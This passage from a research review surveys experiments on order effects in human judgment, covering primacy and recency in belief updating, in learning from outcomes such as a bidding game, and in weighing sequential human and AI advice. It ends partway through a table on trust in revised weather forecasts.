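Practice with feedback did not remove the effect either. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, had 40 students decide whether planes on a simulated naval radar were friendly or hostile. The two clues were whether the plane was on a commercial route and whether it identified itself as a commercial flight. Each clue alone was right 80% of the time, so a plane with one friendly and one hostile clue was equally likely to be either. The students made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

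By the end of the 50 trials, the students knew most of the probabilities well. They then rated a plane that was off the commercial routes but identified itself as commercial, and they rated it friendlier when the identification came second than when the route did. Order had also influenced their decisions about planes with this combination of clues during the trials, but it did not reliably affect decisions about the opposite combination.

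Experienced professionals can show a larger order effect than inexperienced ones. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that the order of information affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, while the client's preferred answer swayed only the inexperienced. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that its senior staff are immune to order effects, although there is little evidence on how experience changes these effects.

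### Order effects in probability experiments

Experiments with beads or coloured balls have an advantage over trials and audits because the experimenter knows how strong each piece of evidence is. Participants see draws from one of two containers and report, usually after every draw, how likely it is that they come from a particular container. In his review, Benjamin cites four such experiments that found primacy, one that did not and five that found recency, but he knows of none that set out to identify both.

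How experimenters group the signals also matters. In one experiment that Benjamin describes, participants saw the same ten signals one, two or five at a time, and their final beliefs differed. He tentatively concludes that people update after each group they see rather than going back over the whole sample. This fits the belief-adjustment model, in which people keep a running belief.

The average recency effect in these experiments appears to be modest. Benjamin combined estimates from studies that measured how much weight people gave to each new signal and to their previous belief. On a log-odds scale, Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1, but the averages were 0.53 for the new signal and 0.88 for the previous belief. People therefore underweighted each new signal, and each update reduced the influence of everything before it by 12%. At that rate, the first of four signals counts for 68%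 as much as the last, and the first of ten counts for 32% as much.

In the earlier example, a first item raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.7 and an equally strong item then counts against it. With a weight of 0.88 on the previous belief, the belief ends at 0.47, or at 0.53 if the order is reversed. The gap is about 5 percentage points, compared with 16 in the belief-adjustment model.

A recency effect that is modest on average can be large in a minority of people. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) showed participants four equally accurate signals (60% or 80% in the main treatments) and asked for their belief after each one. In some sequences, three signals agreed and one conflicted, with the position of the conflicting signal varied. Between a quarter and a third of participants overreacted when it came last. Their beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when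 it came earlier, and they often ended up favouring the wrong answer. Most participants showed almost no order effect.

For the minority, the timing of the conflicting signal hardly mattered once another signal had followed it. Sarnoff cites a similar finding by Kieren and colleagues, whose participants overreacted to a signal that broke a streak, then returned roughly to their original belief after the next one. This suggests that recency bias can wear off quickly. An earlier study of children had already examined this in detail.

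### A short-lived effect on top of a stable belief

In *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, Schlottmann (2018) tested 80 children aged about six and nine. Some used Santa's monthly records to judge how good a fictional child had been all year, and others judged how much treasure was hidden in a city. In both tasks the child saw four cards one at a time, each with a gold star (good behaviour or treasure) or a black dot (naughty behaviour or worthless rock). After each card the child pointed to a position on a 35-centimetre rod. Each child judged eight of the 16 possible four-card sequences.

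Schlottmann then worked out how much each card contributed to each answer. The newest card always had the most weight, especially among the six-year-olds. Its extra weight almost vanished when the next card appeared, and the older cards all counted about equally. The children had a stable belief that reflected the whole series, and also a temporary reaction to the latest card. The stable belief was weaker in the younger children, who gave earlier cards only half as much weight as the older children did. Schlottmann notes that studies of adults have found the same two components.

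This is a problem for any model with a single running belief. If the third card's extra weight carried over into the belief that serves as the next anchor, it would still be visible after the fourth card, and the weights would fall steadily from the newest card to the oldest. Instead, they were nearly flat. In other respects, the children behaved as if they were keeping a running average. They adjusted more to a card that conflicted with the earlier ones, and many kept a finger on the rod to mark their previous answer. Children who used a finger this way showed less recency, though abler children may be more likely to think of it.

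The children also judged the same sequences by giving a single answer at the end, and the recency effect disappeared in both age groups. Practice does not explain the difference, because another group of nine-year-olds who gave the single answers first produced similar results. If forgetting caused the recency effect, it should have affected the single answers at least as much.

A short-lived recency effect can still cause lasting harm if someone must make a decision before it fades. For example, a nurse who must decide immediately after seeing the last score whether to call a doctor makes that decision when the score's influence is strongest.

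Sarnoff also tested the anchor idea more directly. In the belief-adjustment model, a person's current belief contains everything they have learned so far, so someone who has reached 70% through a series of signals should respond to the next signal as if an experimenter had given them a starting probability of 70%. Sarnoff put the same people in both situations. Their beliefs were generally more extreme after a sequence, by as much as 15 percentage points, even among those who showed no order effect. Participants seem to have kept track of the signals as well as the belief those signals had produced.

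### Why the first item sometimes dominates

In the belief-adjustment model, primacy occurs in a short series because people use the first item as an anchor. A rival explanation, called attention decrement, is that people pay less attention to each successive item. Much of the evidence comes from experiments since the 1940s in which people hear a list of adjectives describing someone and then rate that person. The ratings are usually more favourable when the favourable adjectives come first. According to *Number averaging behavior*, earlier studies of this kind had always found primacy when they asked for a single rating at the end. Its own experiments also found primacy when people averaged a series of numbers.

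Using numbers rules out one alternative explanation, that early items change the meaning of later ones. "Cautious" sounds better after "kind" than after "selfish", but the number 70 means the same thing whatever came before it. The result also shows that primacy can occur with the kind of output predictive models produce.

Attention decrement explains why primacy tends to disappear when people respond after every item, since they then have to attend to each one. It also predicts that primacy will disappear if anything else keeps attention on the later items. Anderson and Hubert tested this in 1963 by telling people they would have to recall the adjectives as well as rate the person. Participants still gave only one rating, at the end, but the primacy effect went away. The anchor explanation doesn't predict this, because having to recall the words doesn't change which one came first.

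When the items have causes and connections, as in a trial, primacy may come from the story people build around them. Bond and colleagues cite research in which jurors formed an initial picture of events from the first information and their prior beliefs, and their verdicts tended to agree with it. Later evidence then has to fit an existing story. But a story can also reduce order effects if people wait for all the evidence and look for the account that best explains it. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their jurors did this when judging the evidence in blocks.

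Whether the first or last item dominates may depend on how easily people can explain the last one away. Adelman drew this conclusion in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* from simulations with Patriot air-defence missile officers. The order of information could change the officers' conclusions, whether they worked alone or in pairs. They showed primacy if they could explain away the most recent information and recency if they could not. For example, an officer who has already decided that a plane is friendly might attribute its silence to a broken radio, but could hardly dismiss an attack.

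Benjamin's account and the contrast effect make opposite predictions about strong beliefs. In the belief-adjustment model, which includes the contrast effect, an item against a claim lowers a belief of 0.9 by three times as much as it lowers a belief of 0.3. Benjamin attributes primacy to prior-biased updating, in which people interpret new evidence as agreeing with what they already believe, so a strong belief reduces the effect of evidence against it. He attributes recency to neglect of the earlier belief, a separate error that the same person can make at the same time. This explains how both effects can occur in one sequence, but it doesn't predict which will be stronger. The direction is just as hard to predict in judgments about cause and effect, where *Primacy in causal strength judgments* cites one earlier study that found recency, one that found primacy and one that found neither.

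## How recent outcomes pull on learning and choice

People also learn from the results of their own decisions, often without being asked for a judgment. A bank clerk, for example, acts on a fraud detector's alert and finds out whether the alert was right before handling the next one. If the process producing the outcomes does not change, old outcomes should count as much as the latest. Yet in experiments where the best choice stays the same, people keep switching in response to the latest result.

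### A bidding game with one best answer

In *Recency, Records and Recaps*, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich had people bid for an object whose value only the seller knew. A computer played the seller. In each round it drew a value between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and accepted any bid at least that high. The object was always worth 3 points more to the buyer than to the seller. A buyer who bid 5 therefore made 2 points if the seller's value was 4, but lost 1 point if it was 1.

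The difficulty is that the seller accepts only when the value is below the bid. The seller accepts a bid of b with probability b/10, and the accepted objects have an average value of b/2, so the buyer's expected profit is

(b ÷ 10) × (b/2 + 3 − b) = (b ÷ 10) × (3 − b/2)

A bid of 3 earns the buyer the most, 0.45 points a round on average. Raising the bid to 4 wins extra objects, which add 0.25 points a round, but the buyer also pays one more point for every object that a bid of 3 would have won, which takes away 0.30. A bid of 6 breaks even, and anything higher loses points on average.

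In the first experiment, 190 people passed a quiz on the rules and then played 30 rounds online for real money. Some played a version in which the object was worth 6 points more to the buyer, which makes 6 the best bid. Buyers learned the seller's value only when the seller accepted. Some participants read in the instructions that all values were equally likely and others had to find out, but this made no difference to their bids.

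When the best bid was 3, the average bid was 5.59 in the first five rounds and 5.15 in the last ten. A steady bid of 5.15 would have earned about half the maximum, but participants' bids were worth only about a tenth of it because they varied and the high ones were costly. When the best bid was 6, bids showed no effect of experience, so the average of 6.02 in the last ten rounds does not show that participants learned.

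Fudenberg and Peysakhovich explain both results with a learning rule. A simulated buyer keeps a running score for every possible bid. After each round, it moves each score a fraction of the way towards what that bid would have earned, and it tends to choose the bids with the highest scores. With a high learning rate, simulated buyers come close to the best bid when it is 6 but bid far too much when it is 3. In the extreme case, a buyer who expects the last value to come up again bids exactly that value, which averages 5 in both versions. A rival theory, cursed equilibrium, assumes that buyers ignore what acceptance implies about the value, and it predicts bids of 4 and 5.5, both lower than what people bid.

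People reacted to the outcome of the previous round. Even in the final ten rounds, they raised their bids by an average of 0.41 points after a rejection, which implies a high value, and lowered them by 0.27 after an acceptance. Between 65% and 80% of them were still changing their bids, and the changes were about as large as at the beginning.

Fudenberg and Peysakhovich acknowledge, however, that a buyer who followed the learning rule, with a learning rate high enough to produce average bids above 5, should change bids more from round to round than people did. Recency therefore probably does not fully explain the overbidding. People may also have started with bids that were too high because they misjudged what acceptance implies, and then learned too little from single outcomes to correct the mistake.

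The second experiment, with 75 people, gives cleaner evidence of recency. The computer now revealed the value in every round, whether or not it accepted the bid. Average bids hardly changed, so overbidding did not come from wrong guesses about the values people had missed. Because the values were random and no longer depended on the bids, any link between a value and later bids had to be a reaction to that value. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich compared bids after values of 7 or more with bids after values of 3 or less. The value in one round had a large effect on the next bid and no detectable effect on the two bids after that. Two statistical methods for choosing how many past rounds to use in predicting a bid both selected only one.

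With 75 people, a small effect of older values could have gone unnoticed. But if people had moved their bids halfway towards each new value, the previous value would have had half as much influence as the latest one, and that should have been visible. People seem instead to have had a fairly stable bid that the latest value pushed up or down for one round. Similarly, in Schlottmann's study, children's extra reaction to the newest card almost vanished when the next card appeared.

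### Ten separate outcomes or one average

A buyer can learn very little from a single round about whether 3 is a better bid than 5. If the value is below 3, the lower bid earns 2 more points. If the value is between 3 and 5, the higher bid earns 2 more points on average, and above 5 neither bid wins the object. The lower bid's advantage averages 0.2 points a round, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a buyer would need to see about 200 values to detect it reliably. A buyer who reacts to each value and then disregards it will never detect this advantage.

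The third experiment, with 273 participants, tested whether more outcomes per round would help. The best bid was always 3. Some participants faced one seller in each round, while others made a single bid that applied to ten sellers at once.

| What buyers saw after each round | Average bid in the last ten rounds |
| --- | --- |
| One seller's value and the result | 5.02 |
| Ten sellers' values and the result with each | 5.22 |
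| The average profit from ten sellers and the average value of the objects bought | 4.02 |

Seeing ten detailed outcomes did not help, but seeing a *recap* (a summary such as an average) closed about half the gap between the control group's bids and the best bid. The gain in profit can be larger than that suggests, because small departures from the best bid reduce profit only slightly. For example, a steady bid of 4 earns 89% of the maximum. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich cite an earlier study by Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf in which recaps also helped people in a similar game.

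Fudenberg and Peysakhovich rightly infer that limited memory is not the only cause of recency. If people bid badly because they could remember only the latest round, a round with ten outcomes should have taught them more than a round with one. They also suggest that people lack the capacity to turn many outcomes into a useful summary, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the recap did more than save people arithmetic. It gave the average value of the objects *bought*, which is what people fail to work out in this game. A buyer who bid 5 and saw an average value of 2.5 could tell at once that acceptance implies a low value. The recap also left out the objects the buyer had missed, whose high values tended to push the next bid up. An average of all ten values, bought or not, would usually have been close to 5 and might not have helped.

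The experiment also leaves open whether a history of earlier rounds would help, because all ten outcomes shown in that condition came from the current round.

Outside the laboratory, people can keep records and calculate averages, and the economist David Levine has argued that such aids are critical to most economic decisions. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich respond that field studies have found costly effects of recency and incomplete learning in credit card fees, share offerings and stock market participation. For the stock market they cite *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel's 2011 paper on whether the economic conditions people have experienced affect the risks they take. If investors do give their own experience more weight than the historical record, lack of data is an unlikely reason, since they can look up returns from before they were born. But they may believe that those returns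 came from a different economy. The process that generates returns is not known to be stationary, so giving extra weight to recent experience is not necessarily a bias.

### When people choose how much to see

In another kind of experiment, people can look at as many outcomes as they like before making one choice. In *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which 50 students saw two boxes on a screen. Each click on a box drew a random payoff from it. Clicks were free, and when students felt ready, they chose one box for a final draw that paid real money. In one problem, the first box always paid 3 points, while the second paid 32 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise.

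Students drew a median of only 15 times per problem. The researchers split each student's draws from each box into an earlier and a later half, and checked which box had the higher average payoff in each half. The later half predicted 75% of the choices and the earlier half 59%.

This kind of recency bias leads people to neglect rare events. Someone who considers only the last draw from each box will see a zero from the second box nine times out of ten and choose the sure 3 points, although the second box gives 3.2 points on average.

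Hertwig and colleagues also fitted a learning rule in which draw number t from a box gets a weight of (1/t)^φ when it arrives. If φ is 1, all draws end up with equal weight. They estimated φ at 0.29, which gives the seventh draw a weight of 57% when it arrives, instead of the 14% it would get if φ were 1. This implies a very strong recency effect, but the estimate is based on the choice percentages from only six problems.

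Later evidence points to a much weaker effect. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig list 21 earlier findings on order in such experiments. Ten showed recency, nine showed no order effect and two showed primacy. They then pooled and reanalysed the raw data from many experiments. When people decided for themselves when to stop, the later part of the sequence predicted about 4 to 8 percentage points more choices than the earlier part, compared with 16 points in the 2004 study. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, there was no recency effect. Dividing these fixed sequences into three parts also revealed no order effect, so primacy and recency are unlikely to have been cancelling out.

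The difference may arise because people who can stop at any time must keep evaluating the boxes as they go, while people who know that more draws are coming can wait until the end to evaluate them. Evaluating along the way resembles the step-by-step response that the belief-adjustment model associates with recency.

The other possible explanation is that people give recent draws no extra weight, and the apparent effect comes from when they stop drawing. Suppose someone counts every draw equally and stops as soon as one box is clearly ahead. The last few draws put that box ahead, so they will agree with the choice more often than the early draws do. Wulff and colleagues showed by simulation that such stopping rules can produce an apparent recency effect, although they found neither explanation fully satisfying. The same could happen with algorithmic advice. A doctor who consults one model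 after another until the answer seems clear will usually agree with the last model, even if every model had the same influence.

Stopping rules cannot explain the reactions in the bidding game, where everyone played 30 rounds and the values were random.

### Effects that do not simply fade

With a fixed learning rate, an outcome influences the next decision most and each later decision less. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, describe a different pattern. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, a later analysis, traces this pattern for rare gains. After a risky option produces a rare gain, people are relatively likely to choose it in the next round. The likelihood falls to its lowest point one round later, then rises for about 15 rounds before falling again.

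Rare losses also produce a wave, but only when people can see what the rejected option would have paid. Without that information, someone who avoids an option after a loss learns nothing more about it and has little reason to return to it.

No fixed learning rate can produce a wave in which people lose interest in a risky option right after a rare gain and regain it later. Plonsky and colleagues suggest that people look for patterns by comparing the present with similar moments in the past. Right after a rare gain, a person can recall few similar moments, and probably none was followed by a second gain, so the risky option would lose its appeal. After a long run of ordinary outcomes, the person can recall many similar moments, and a gain likely followed at least one of them, so the appeal would return.

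People's stated expectations may also move in the opposite direction from their choices. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, asked 24 students to choose 100 times between two buttons. Students always lost 3 points with one button. With the other, they lost 20 points in 15% of rounds and otherwise nothing, so the average loss was the same for both. In the second half of the task, students also estimated the chance of a 20-point loss in the next round.

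Students' choices followed the latest outcome. Over the whole task, they chose the risky button 56% of the time right after a 20-point loss and 77% of the time after other rounds. Yet their estimates showed negative recency, as they put the chance of another loss at 18% right after a loss, compared with 28% at other times.

A second experiment, with 40 students and 400 rounds, found the same pattern on average, but the differences were only 4 or 5 percentage points. Eleven students showed the pattern individually and five showed the exact opposite, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, where the rare outcome was a gain, estimates showed no negative recency.

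Barron and Yechiam also surveyed 85 Israeli students about a period of frequent suicide bombings. On a scale from 1 to 5, one group rated themselves more cautious on the day after a fatal attack (3.56 on average) than on the day after a day without one (2.58). A separate group rated the chance of a new attack lower after an attack (2.21) than after a day without one (3.52). In fact, attacks were almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, though the difference was only marginally significant. If it was real, the students' reported caution matched the danger better than their beliefs did.

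A larger study contradicts the finding about choices. *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports similar tasks with 412 students, about 30% of whom gave estimates without making choices. For about five rounds after a rare bad outcome, people thought another one was less likely and took the risk more often. Both tendencies then gradually reversed. In the two larger experiments, 83% of participants who made choices tended to avoid the risky option when they had just given a higher estimate of the danger.

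The study by Szollosi and colleagues is the stronger evidence on choices because it is larger. In both that study and Barron and Yechiam's, estimates of the danger fell right after a rare loss. Someone who has just seen a model fail may therefore say that another failure is unlikely. It is less clear whether that person will also rely on the model, so an evaluator needs to measure both the person's estimate of the risk and their reliance on the model.

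### Adjusting to real change

Reacting strongly to recent outcomes is sensible if conditions have changed. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), people watched a computer draw balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before any draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each urn. In two of the three experiments, they estimated the probability that the switch had already happened.

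They should react more strongly to blue balls when each urn has a higher share of its main colour and when a switch is more likely. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If 60% of the balls in each urn are its main colour and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%, the probability that a switch has happened is 17%. If those figures are 90% and 10%, the probability is 92%.

The second figure comes from comparing three possibilities. A switch before the first ball has a probability of 0.10 and makes each of the two blue balls nine times as likely as it would be with no switch. A switch between the two balls has a probability of 0.09 and makes only the second blue ball nine times as likely. No switch has a probability of 0.81. The odds of a switch are therefore (0.10 × 81 + 0.09 × 9) to 0.81, or 11 to 1.

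Massey and Wu found that people paid too much attention to the colours they saw and too little to the system that produced them, a pattern they call system neglect. Someone who answered 60% in both cases would overreact in the first and underreact in the second. People were most likely to overreact when the system was stable and the signals were noisy, and to underreact when the system was unstable and the signals were precise. If the same holds for algorithms, people would overreact to two misses by a stable model with a noisy record, and underreact to clear test failures in a model that its developers update every week.

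Experience helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students 20 series of ten balls from the same system. After every series, the students found out whether and when the switch had happened. System neglect weakened only modestly and average performance did not improve, although students did learn in some of the systems with precise signals. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports system neglect even in an experiment that displayed the relevant probabilities on the screen.

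People did somewhat better in Jones and Sieck's medical diagnosis task. Participants adjusted to how often diseases repeated, which they had to learn from feedback alone. But even when the previous diagnosis carried no information, they thought a disease about 15 percentage points more likely if the last patient had had it and had shown identical symptoms.

In Jones and Sieck's second experiment, 237 students each saw 300 hypothetical patients. For some students, the diagnoses followed a more complicated pattern in which a disease was more likely if the previous patient had it and less likely if the patient before that had it. These students relied on the latest diagnosis about as much as students who saw no pattern. Jones and Sieck had considered that people might combine recent outcomes into one overall impression, in which case the two opposing influences would interfere with each other.

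People therefore adjust in the right direction but often too little, and they can err by relying too much on old experience as well as by overreacting to new experience. In research on choices from experience, *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* notes that people find change hard to detect and that researchers have proposed both primacy and recency as explanations.

### Why recent outcomes have extra influence

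Which remedy will work depends on why a person favors recent outcomes. A list of past outcomes could help someone who forgets them, and an average could help someone who cannot combine them. Neither would do much for someone who believes that old outcomes no longer apply.

Several findings fit poorly with **limited memory**, the most obvious explanation for recency. In the data they analysed, Wulff and colleagues found no recency when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, even though people usually saw more draws in that case and forgetting should have caused more recency. Szollosi and colleagues asked students at the end how many rare outcomes they had seen. The average answer ranged from 14.6 to 15.5 across conditions, and the correct number was 18. Individual answers varied widely, so some students remembered badly, but the averages do not suggest that students had forgotten most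 of the older events. Memory may still contribute to recency when people see a long series only once and have no record of it.

**Limited computation** fits the bidding game better, since showing ten outcomes did not help but showing an average did. Part of that benefit may be due to what the recap averaged, though. Limited computation also cannot fully explain the sampling experiments, because longer sequences are harder to combine and should have produced more recency.

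**Reliance on small samples** can look like recency bias even when people give recent outcomes no extra weight. Suppose someone bases a choice on five past outcomes. An event with a 10% chance will be missing from those five 59% of the time, whether they are the latest five or five from anywhere in the past. Either way, the person will tend to neglect rare events, so that neglect is not enough to show recency bias. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* compared models of both kinds on one dataset and found that those in which people sample past experiences at random predicted overall choice rates and individual decisions better than those that update a weighted average after each outcome.

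**An expectation of change** could make some of the behaviour reasonable, since few real environments stay the same. In the experiments by Szollosi and colleagues, 77% of participants gave estimates that rose or fell systematically with the time since the last rare outcome, as if the risk were changing. Fewer participants showed such patterns when they made no choices and earned money only for accurate estimates. This suggests people can set aside an expectation of change when they have a reason to focus on the underlying rate.

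But this explanation has limits too. Bidders who knew that every value from 0 to 10 was equally likely bid no better than those who did not. Massey and Wu's participants knew the exact chance of a change but still gave it too little weight.

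## Several recommendations on one case, received one at a time

A nurse with four risk scores for one patient has to act before finding out which score was closest, using only the scores and their own impression of the patient. Most experiments on this situation use human advice, and very few vary the order of the advice.

### Sampling opinions one at a time

Hütter and Ache ran three experiments in which students estimated the calories in 20 dishes, saw estimates that supposedly came from earlier participants, and then gave a final answer. In the second and third experiments, students could ask for up to 20 estimates per dish. They looked at about eight on average in the second and ten in the third.

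The third experiment, with 58 students, comes closest to a test of serial position. The first piece of advice was either close to the student's own estimate (25 calories away on average) or far from it (274 calories away). Every later piece came at random from the same pool. Students looked at slightly more opinions after a distant first opinion than after a close one, and they gave the advice as a whole more weight (0.22 compared with 0.15).

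The design can't establish a primacy effect, though the difference may look like one. Hütter and Ache measured the weight of advice against the average of all the opinions a student saw, so we can't tell how much weight the student gave each opinion. They also never presented the distant opinion last. The difference depends on how they treated extreme values, since it reversed when they kept every trial.

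The experiments show that even a long run of advice moves people little. Someone who weighs nine opinions equally with their own should give the advice 90% of the total weight. Students in the third experiment fell short of this standard by more than 60 percentage points on average. Even if the last opinion had received all of the 0.22 weight given to advice, the estimate would have moved less than a quarter of the way towards that opinion.

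Measuring how people divide weight among several opinions requires a separate estimate for each opinion's weight. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose a regression that can provide these estimates. When they applied it to earlier findings, they saw no evidence that people weighted multiple pieces of advice differently, or of systematic order effects in sequential collaboration, where people take turns revising a shared estimate. These results count against a strong recency bias in weighing human advice, but they don't rule out a small one, or opposite biases in different people that cancel out.

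### Comparing each new opinion with the current belief

The order of opinions can matter even to someone who tries to weigh each one by its quality. Suppose a nurse weights each new score and the current estimate by the inverse of their error variances. Order makes no difference if the nurse knows that all the scores are equally precise, because the learning rates then fall as described earlier.

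Order does matter if the nurse judges the models' precision by how far their scores lie from the current estimate. Suppose the nurse's own estimate is 60, with an error variance of 100, and two models give scores of 60 and 90. The nurse initially assumes the models' error variance is also 100, and after each score replaces it with the average of 100 and the squared distances so far.

If the 60 comes first, it makes the nurse more confident, so the 90 then looks like a mistake and gets a weight of only 9%. The final estimate is 62.7. If the 90 comes first, the nurse is less confident when it arrives, so its final weight is 13% and the final estimate is 64.0. The outlying score therefore has more influence when it comes first, although the nurse has no preference for early information. We can't tell from Hütter and Ache's data whether people reason like this, because the students gave no estimates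 between opinions.

In a long sequence, underweighting each opinion can limit the accuracy lost to recency. In a simulation in *Returning advice taking to the wild*, Ache's doctoral dissertation, a low weight on advice gave more accurate results than equal weighting with one's own judgment when people updated several times. Suppose someone receives four opinions, each independent of their own estimate and equally accurate. If they move halfway to each opinion, the result is only as precise as an average of three opinions. If they move a fifth of the way each time, their own estimate gets too much weight, but the result is as precise as an average of 3.8 opinions.

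### Advice before and after a first estimate

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two of several explanations for why people favour their own first estimate. People may anchor on their own number and adjust too little, or they may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own view but not the advisor's. The explanations are compatible, and both imply that people weigh every later recommendation against their first estimate.

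The pull toward one's own initial judgment can be weaker when experts use AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessed tissue samples on their own and then again with an AI recommendation. The average weight of advice was 0.51, well above the average that Bailey and colleagues found for neutrally described advisors. In a regression, the pathologists' own assessments still carried slightly more weight than the AI's. The AI's influence appeared to grow under time pressure.

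Hütter and Ache cite two earlier studies in which advice influenced people much more strongly when they gave no initial judgment, and people were unaware of the influence. Without an initial judgment, people may use the advice as their starting point.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a high or low anchor before background information about the question, and others saw it afterwards. The researchers divided each estimate's distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower figure means a stronger pull from the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second.

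A recency effect would have produced the opposite result, because the second group saw the anchor just before answering. The size of the difference between the groups is uncertain, because the paper reports 0.52 standard deviations but its own averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8. An anchor also differs from a recommendation that people have reason to trust.

These findings suggest that when someone consults several models, the first score could have extra influence if they read it before forming a view of the case. Writing down their own estimate before seeing any scores would probably reduce the influence of all of them. Both predictions are based on experiments with a single piece of advice or a single anchor, so they still need testing with a sequence of algorithmic recommendations.

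A late recommendation may also have no influence because the person has already decided. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants watched descriptions of medical emergencies and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion. On one of the displays, an AI recommendation appeared at the end of the description. In 31 of the 102 decisions where that recommendation was wrong, the participant answered and moved on before it appeared. Answering early kept the wrong recommendation from influencing them, but it would also have kept them from using a correct one. Counting these cases as deliberate rejections of the advice would be a mistake, since the participants never saw it.

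### Second opinions and panels of AI advisors

A second opinion can change how much people rely on the first. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw recommendations from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, and most also saw another person's judgment. The second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

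This trade-off arises because, if second opinions contradict this AI at random, three out of four contradictions will concern reviews that it classified correctly. A second experiment, with 516 people, found similar effects whether the label attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

In a third experiment with 336 participants, some could request a second opinion. Those who did followed the AI less often when it was wrong, without rejecting more of its correct recommendations, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than that from the other experiments, because people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't. In the first two experiments, the AI's recommendation and the second opinion appeared together, so the results don't show which would have more influence if it came last.

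Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, presented AI advice one piece at a time. In the first study, 260 participants each made 50 predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices. After giving a first answer, they saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisors, each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. For incomes and dating, people with three advisors were more accurate than people with one, but having five did not improve accuracy further.

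The degree of agreement greatly affected how often people switched to the majority's answer. The table shows these rates for people who were predicting incomes and had initially disagreed with the majority.

| Panel | Split | Switched to the majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three advisors | 3 to 0 | 84% |
| Three advisors | 2 to 1 | 44% |
| Five advisors | 5 to 0 | 88% |
| Five advisors | 4 to 1 | 74% |
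| Five advisors | 3 to 2 | 30% |

Tsuchiya and Baba analysed the size of the majority but not the position of each piece of advice. Data like theirs could still reveal a recency effect. Suppose a participant predicts a low income and the panel splits two to one in favour of high. If the latest advice has extra influence, the participant should switch less often when the single "low" comes last than when it comes first.

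Agreement can also make people less careful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI combined an assessment of an image and an assessment of written attributes into one recommendation, and some participants also saw the two assessments. When the assessments agreed, seeing them raised the share of correct recommendations that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong recommendations that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing a conflict between the assessments did not lead people to correct the AI more often.

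A nurse who receives matching scores from two models may become too confident, especially if both models were trained on the same records. The agreement would cause the overconfidence, so swapping the order of the scores would make no difference. An observer could still mistake it for a recency effect, because the nurse's behaviour changes right after the second score arrives.

### Few experiments vary the order of AI advice

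None of these experiments reports giving the same AI recommendation early to some people and late to others, then comparing how much weight each group gave it. Direct evidence of recency bias across several algorithmic recommendations on one case is therefore very scarce, even though experiments with multiple AI advisors have become more common.

The experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) would be easy to adapt into a test of recency bias. Participants make a forecast and then see recommendations from a company's AI and a personal AI. The average of the two recommendations equals the outcome exactly, except when a limit on the range of values interferes, so the correct weights are known to be equal. But the recommendations appear automatically after the first forecast, and all participants go through the scenarios in the same order. If the experimenters showed the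 recommendations one at a time and randomised which came first, any extra weight on the second would be a clear recency bias.

The closest recent experiment to vary order is in *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*. Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues showed made-up results from studies of psychological hypotheses to 930 US residents. People changed their beliefs more when they saw the results all at once than one at a time. The effect of order depended on what people already believed. The more strongly they believed a hypothesis beforehand, the more they changed their beliefs when supporting results came after contrary ones, compared with the reverse or an alternating order.

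Schreiner and colleagues suggest that people remember individual results and combine them when they need to make a judgment, rather than continuously updating a single belief as they do in the belief-adjustment model. If the same applies to algorithmic advice, presenting recommendations one at a time could reduce their total influence as well as change the relative influence of each. But study results that support or contradict a hypothesis differ from numerical predictions, and people may have stronger prior beliefs about psychology than about a patient they have just met.

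### When one source revises its forecast

When a forecast is revised, the latest figure often deserves all the weight, but people may take the change as a sign that the source is unreliable. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, describe a windstorm forecast in Washington State in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic winds. By late Friday an extreme storm looked less likely, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and the forecast was heavily criticized.

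Burgeno and Joslyn compared how changing a forecast and getting it wrong affect people's trust in it. They had students advise schools on whether to close for snow, and told them to recommend closing if they expected at least 6 inches. On each of 24 trials, the students saw two forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. They then learned how much snow fell and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

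In the first experiment, which analysed data from 363 students, both inconsistency and inaccuracy reduced trust, but inaccuracy reduced it more.

| Forecasts | Average trust |
| --- | --- |
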